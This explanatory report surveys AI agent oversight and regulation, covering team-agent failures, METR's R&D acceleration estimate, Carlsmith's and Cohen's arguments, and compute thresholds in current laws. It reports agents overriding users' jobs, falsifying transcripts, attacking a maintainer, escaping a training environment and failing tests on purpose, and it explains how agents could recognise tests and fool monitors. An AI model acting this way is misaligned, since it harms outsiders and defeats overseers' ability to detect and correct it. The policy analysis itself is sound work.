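In a fourth setting, where personal assistants shared food orders or bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

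In larger teams, often no agent took on the work. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the larger teams had fewer active agents (about 1.6, compared with 2.6). GPT and Qwen agents often did too much instead. They cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. These changes usually improved the group's total.

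In these tests, a single agent has the clear advantage of receiving every user's information. But missing information doesn't explain all the teams' failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient in the clinic scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

The remedy that worked depended on the setting. A lead agent improved how teams used the computing budget. In the clinic, instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The failures can be fixed, but a person has to find out what went wrong in each setting before writing instructions to fix it.

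### Faster AI research leaves less time to respond

Oversight also depends on how quickly AI systems change. A developer needs time to test a model, investigate incidents and fix faults, and a government may need years to pass a law. If agents speed up AI research, more capable systems will arrive before this work is finished.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

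Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The next table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would occur during a six-month safety investigation under each figure.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Old-pace progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 times | 6.6 months |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 times | 8.4 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 11.4 months |
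| Highest alternative | 2.9 times | 17.4 months |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure was lower when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The estimate also depends partly on models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also warned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or model can grade, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

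Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

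METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain it. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that another kind of computing power matters, the kind researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

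In this model, doubling both inputs would double progress, but achieving the same gain through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that AI would then account for less than 50% of the acceleration. As a rough check, multiplying labour's 55% by METR's 80% gives 44%.

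This dispute affects predictions of whether progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues against a strict computing bottleneck because progress has roughly doubled through more labour, without a matching rise in computing growth. If Tadepalli is right that research computing grew too, that evidence is weaker. Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible, and expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without a feedback loop. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

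Having less time to respond is a problem for people overseeing AI, whatever the cause. Anthropic's public information had already fallen behind, as METR found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

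Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it meets if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that the company had already met it. A threshold gives people time to prepare only if they learn that the company is close to it before the company crosses it.

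Agents may speed up some safety research too. But seeing how a model behaves over six months of real use will still take six months, and legislators will still need time to agree.

### Are agents easier to supervise than people?

An agent's transcript can show every command, every result and much of its written reasoning, whereas an employer rarely knows what an employee was thinking when making a decision. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could hardly have reconstructed what about 1,200 agents did without such transcripts, although agents had falsified parts of some of them. Researchers can also restart an agent from the same point with different information, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

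Agents are also easier to pause, but someone has to know when to pause them. In the stop-request tests by Biyani and colleagues, the best models almost always obeyed a request they could verify. The AI Security Institute's staff, however, took about three days to notice what their agents were doing.

Agents can also help with checking, and they can be useful even if they are less careful than people. Suppose a person has time to read 500 of an agent's 10,000 actions and notices 90% of the faults in them. If the faults are spread evenly, the person finds 4.5% of the total. An AI checker that reads all 10,000 actions but notices only half of the faults finds about 11 times as many.

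The advantage shrinks if the checker makes the same mistakes as the agent. This is likely when both run on the same model, and it may be one reason why peer review helped the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* so little. People also have to judge the actions the checker flags, which would be 10,000 actions if it flags 1% of a million.

Companies can help more people judge whether human oversight is working. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight figures would be especially useful, because the public evidence still mostly measures how often users click "approve", which is weak evidence of whether they would have caught a serious problem.

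## Should such agents be treated as a distinct class of risk?

Laws on fraud, hacking, negligence and product safety already apply to people and companies that use AI agents. Separate rules for highly capable, long-horizon agents make sense only if the usual ways of managing a dangerous product would fail for them. Joseph Carlsmith argues that such agents could work against attempts to correct them, and Michael Cohen argues that nobody could test them safely. These arguments justify extra rules for some agents, but those agents are hard to define in law because every practical definition includes some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones.

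### A hazard that works against its own repair

An AI agent that seeks power might resist attempts to correct it. It might hide a fault, copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running, and greater capability would make it better at all of these. Engineers repairing a leaking chemical plant can assume that the leak won't adapt to what they do. Governments have long experience with criminals and hostile states, which also resist correction, but product regulators rarely have to consider that a product might plan around a recall.

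Carlsmith turned this concern into a six-premise argument about the years up to 2070. The argument is about APS systems, his term for capable agents that plan and understand what power would do for them. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
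|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
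| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He called the numbers unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Because the estimate is the product of several probabilities, small changes to each can change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%.

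Critics of this method, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think it tends to produce totals that are too low. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and six premises at 90% each multiply to only 53%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and to adjust the later ones accordingly. Suppose aligning agents is equally likely to be hard or easy, and premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 70% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise is 40% likely by itself, and multiplying the three gives 6.4%. But if premise 3 is true, alignment is probably hard, which makes the other two more likely. The correct probability that all three are true is the average of 0.7³ and 0.1³, or about 17%.

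Carlsmith anticipated these problems. He repeated the exercise with three broader premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six being true, which makes his total a lower bound. A single overall guess has the opposite weakness, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* also gives probabilities to a series of assumptions, but puts the risk above 35%. Assigning a probability to each premise is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

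Carlsmith's probabilities for the first two premises should now be higher, because agents can break into well-secured test networks and companies compete to sell agents that carry out long projects. If both premises were certain and the other four probabilities were unchanged, the combined probability would be 9.9%.

People may be able to correct AI agents even if the agents resist. Carlsmith thought people might contain a series of worsening failures, such as agents stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and respond with recalls, laws and treaties. People have restrained other technologies, cutting back nuclear power in some countries in response to accidents and refraining from cloning humans on ethical grounds. Carlsmith feared that correction would fail if AI advanced too fast, if cautious companies lost out to careless ones, or if agents with long-term goals behaved well until misbehaving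 became worth the risk. The last possibility also makes safety tests hard to trust, because such agents could pass them.

### An agent that nobody can safely test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate legal class for "long-term planning agents." In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen defined these as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn reward over a long period. An earlier argument by Cohen suggests that such an agent could have reason to take control of its own reward.

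A developer could test whether a capable agent of this kind would escape human control by giving it an opportunity to do so. The agent may take the opportunity if it is real, but if it is simulated, the agent may recognise the test and behave well in order to be released. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, describes this as the central dilemma.

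A calculation with invented figures shows how much a developer can learn from a simulated test. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous. A safe agent always passes, and a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test.

| Chance that a dangerous agent recognises the test | Chance that an agent is dangerous after passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
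| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the developer has learned nothing. Tests of the same kind are not independent, since an agent that can recognise one will probably recognise the others. If they were independent, and a dangerous agent had a 90% chance of recognising each one, passing 20 of them would lower the risk to 1.3%.

Cohen expects tricks to work for a while and then fail. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that a test catches the most advanced agents of the day, but none of that evidence would apply to the first agent that recognized the test.

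Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and introduce mandatory reporting and production controls. Since nobody can safely measure the dangerous abilities, they would classify a system as dangerously capable if its developer had used enough resources that the system might have those abilities. In the interview, Cohen called the amount of computing used in training a crude way to estimate whether a system might have them. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and relax the ban once researchers could show that a particular design was safe. He accepted that the rule would stop some harmless and even "magnificent" agents.

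Cohen also described a kind of agent that could avoid the problem. It would work in a sealed room with one person and care only about reward in the current session. Opening the door would end the session, so the agent would gain nothing from what happened outside. But this agent would be inconvenient for most businesses, because it couldn't act in the wider economy while it worked.

The proposed definition has a gap because it covers only algorithms that people designed to pursue goals over a long time horizon. An agent might acquire such a goal by accident, when a goal learned on short training tasks generalises to longer periods. Its developer could then truthfully say that nobody had designed it to plan that far ahead. The exemption for imitators is also less useful than it was in 2024, when Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their strength to imitating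 human text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily to train agents.

### When agents misbehave openly

In July 2026, agents behaved badly in tests, contrary to Cohen's argument, which predicts that capable agents will behave well in them. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer during a test, apparently believing that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, but it still sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Tests can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour even in a model that suspects it is being tested.

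To hide its intentions, an agent must recognise a test, have a goal that lasts beyond it, and expect good behaviour to serve that goal. The July agents mostly seem to have been trying to pass their tests, and cheating looked like a way to do it. They were probably not the far-sighted agents Cohen describes, so their failures don't refute his argument, but they do show that it doesn't yet apply to every highly capable agent.

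A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. When developers see misbehaviour, they train the model to stop, which may remove the behaviour or only teach the model when to avoid it. Either could explain the lower attack rates of Anthropic's later models.

The AI Security Institute made its test more realistic by giving its agents internet access, but this also exposed outsiders to the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

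Developers can test agents in ways that fall between an obvious simulation and a real chance to escape. Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from real programming sessions are hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A company could also leave an agent a real but minor temptation, such as the password to an account containing $100. A short-sighted agent might take the money, but a patient one would have reason to wait for something better, so this kind of test would be least effective on the agents that Cohen worries about most.

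Cohen's argument therefore supports a rule that a clean test record should not be enough by itself to let a developer give a highly capable agent the means to escape control. It gives weaker support to a ban on building such agents, which depends on the further claim that developers couldn't contain them even before release. The OpenAI incident lends that claim some support, because it happened inside the company during experiments, but people did eventually stop those agents.

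### Is AI a normal technology?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will resemble those of electricity or the internet, spreading over decades as organisations learn to use it. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They argue that the danger comes mainly from power, and that people decide how much power a system gets. For example, an agent that can design a sophisticated fraud does little harm if it has no access to money or messages.

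In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour regulating how people use AI over creating a special class of model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't know whether the sender wants to advertise a product or steal a password, so the email service is a better place to stop the theft. For agents, they recommend methods engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as limiting each system's access to what it needs, monitoring it, and adding fail-safes that stop it if something goes wrong. They also expect organisations to trust a system with important jobs only after it has worked reliably on minor ones.

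The July incidents partly support them. Better isolation and live monitoring could have stopped both attacks early, and neither measure requires a theory of what agents want. But the agents got access to Hugging Face's servers by finding and using credentials, not because anyone at OpenAI decided to give it to them, so their capability helped determine how much power they had. People also loosen limits to save effort, as when experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action. And a good record on minor jobs is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if it is waiting for a larger opportunity.

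OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* takes a position between the two. It applies the normal-technology view to systems roughly as capable as those that existed at the time of writing, and recommends little additional regulation for most of them. It contrasts this with a second school of thought, which concerns superintelligence. This divides systems by capability and leaves open how to treat a moderately capable agent that runs unattended for weeks.

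Chan et al. and OpenAI's Shavit et al. both found that agency has no sharp boundary. That alone is a weak objection to a separate class, since laws set speed limits and minimum driving ages even though danger changes gradually with speed and age. A more serious difficulty is that agency has several dimensions, and an agent can score high on one and low on another. Danger can also come from a group of agents. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had separate tasks but worked together, so each could have passed under a rule that assessed goals and plans one agent at a time.

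Another objection is that headlines about scheming agents can draw attention away from decisions people are responsible for, such as whether to disclose an incident. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), by the journalist Glyn Moody, says that talk of rogue agents unhelpfully treats software as human and hides other important issues. Moody describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One of their accounts had a name that looked like the administrator's, with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin "e". OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

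But a separate legal class need not excuse anyone. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does even if they took reasonable care, because the law treats tigers as unusually dangerous. A similar rule for certain agents would make their developers and operators more responsible. Moody's own article also reports researchers' growing concern about these systems rather than dismissing it.

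### Three ways to draw the line

A regulator could define the class by the computing power used to train a system, what the system can do in tests, or how long it acts on its own.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, using the approximation

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives the example of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

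Osogami argues that training compute is a poor guide to the abilities of agents, although it predicted those of most earlier language models fairly well. Agents gain much of their ability by doing more computing while they work. Limiting that computing would also be difficult, because researchers know less about how it affects ability and because several agents can split the work. One agent may store results for another to use, which makes it unclear where a single run ends. If an agent keeps learning as it works, its training never quite finishes.

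Measuring capability directly avoids some of these problems, since a rule about hacking could rely on a hacking test. But the developer must build the system before anyone can test it, and the result depends on the tools and software around the model. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. An agent may also deliberately do badly when tested, as some did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

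Osogami would instead regulate how long an agent operates autonomously, measured by the number of actions it takes in sequence. He assumes that developers can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, and that a few actions in a row add little risk. Nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has chosen them for their combined effect, so he would prohibit sequences of that length until there is evidence that they are safe. In its simplest form, his rule would allow sequences of T actions only after experience had shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A regulator could apply the rule using the agent's own records of its actions, without needing to know the state of the whole world.

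This is the only one of the three that directly limits unattended running time, but it requires a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a serious incident happens in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without one. Even then, increases in risk too small to detect can compound. If each extra action raised the risk by 1%, going from 100 actions to 800 would multiply it by about a thousand.

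Osogami also mentions that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date it had chosen in advance. A long, clean record would therefore be weak evidence that such an agent is safe. His assumption about single actions is too optimistic for ordinary accidents, since deleting a production database takes only one command.

| Basis of the rule | When it can apply | Harmless system it might catch | Dangerous system it might miss |
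|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A large model that only answers questions | An agent whose developer trained it efficiently |
| Measured capability | After training | A theorem prover with no outside access | An agent that fails tests on purpose |
| Length of autonomous operation | While the agent works | An agent solving unrelated maths problems all weekend | A group of agents that each work briefly and pass on their notes |

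A regulator would leave fewer gaps if it used compute or revenue to decide which companies must report to it, then applied stricter rules to particular uses. For example, it could require real-time monitoring of any agent that does well on hacking tests, can reach the internet and runs for more than a few hours without a person checking it. The agents in the AI Security Institute's test would have met all three conditions, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring for them.

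### What current laws use

No major law yet treats long-horizon agents as a separate class. The main laws on advanced AI use compute to decide which models they cover, and their detailed requirements address some of the dangers of agents.

| Law | Compute threshold | Company threshold | Where agents come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the fullest duties | Some cases of lost control or deception count as incidents that companies must report |
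| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | The code names loss of control as a risk that companies must assess |

California's law comes closest to Carlsmith's concern. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and one that carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test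 designed to produce such behaviour. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI are a hard case because they arose in a test, but it was a test of hacking, and the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise, and regulators can also designate models below that threshold. For models in this group, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to consider what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what access it has. The capabilities it lists include long-horizon planning, autonomous operation and evading human oversight. The code therefore treats these properties as sources of risk, but it asks companies to consider them only after a model has entered the high-impact group for another reason.

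### Strong models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that these included some of the most capable models of their time. Outside estimates had been much higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less.

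A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside the definitions of a frontier model in California and New York, however well it performs. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would be covered in Europe but not in either state. Anthropic could still be subject to the state laws, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with the company's strongest models having used more. But a smaller company could build a comparable model without ever reaching the threshold.

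Better training methods will widen the gap. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then also cover older or less efficient models that can do much less. California officials are to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, which may be too slow if new generations of models arrive only months apart.

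Treaties could be weakened more than domestic laws. Many plans for an international slowdown rely on governments watching the largest data centres, and backslashN worries that a group could soon train a dangerous model on machines too small for anyone to monitor. Nesov thinks that depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that recent improvements had cut the computing needed for training to about a third, so a model as strong as the first Claude Fable 5 might now take 10²⁶ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁶. If he is right, monitoring the largest sites would still help for a time, but each improvement in training would shorten that time.

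### Limits on capability itself

In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits based on what models can do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

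According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposed limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal gives no value for that limit, names nobody to check compliance, and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. Downes concluded that it amounts to having no limits. That fairly describes its present legal force, but requiring that people be able to monitor a model before its developer goes further would be a real restriction if someone enforced it. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage by restricting its rivals too.

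OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose p is the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

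Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and teaches models to write code and solve problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Faisal reports.

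| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies might respond to such a limit by pretraining smaller models and relying more on later training, which could be less safe.

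With long-horizon agents, this side effect would be especially unfortunate. A limit on loss would restrict pure prediction but not reinforcement learning, which is the stage that most directly trains a model to complete long tasks and the one where reward hacking arises. The limit could even hold back a design like Bengio's Scientist AI, which is supposed to predict extremely well and have no goals.

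Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public can't use. The second measure is the most relevant to the danger that Carlsmith and Cohen describe, because an agent that people can reliably monitor is much easier to correct. But an agent that wanted to be released would have a reason to let the monitors catch it during testing, so that it seemed less able to evade them than it really was.
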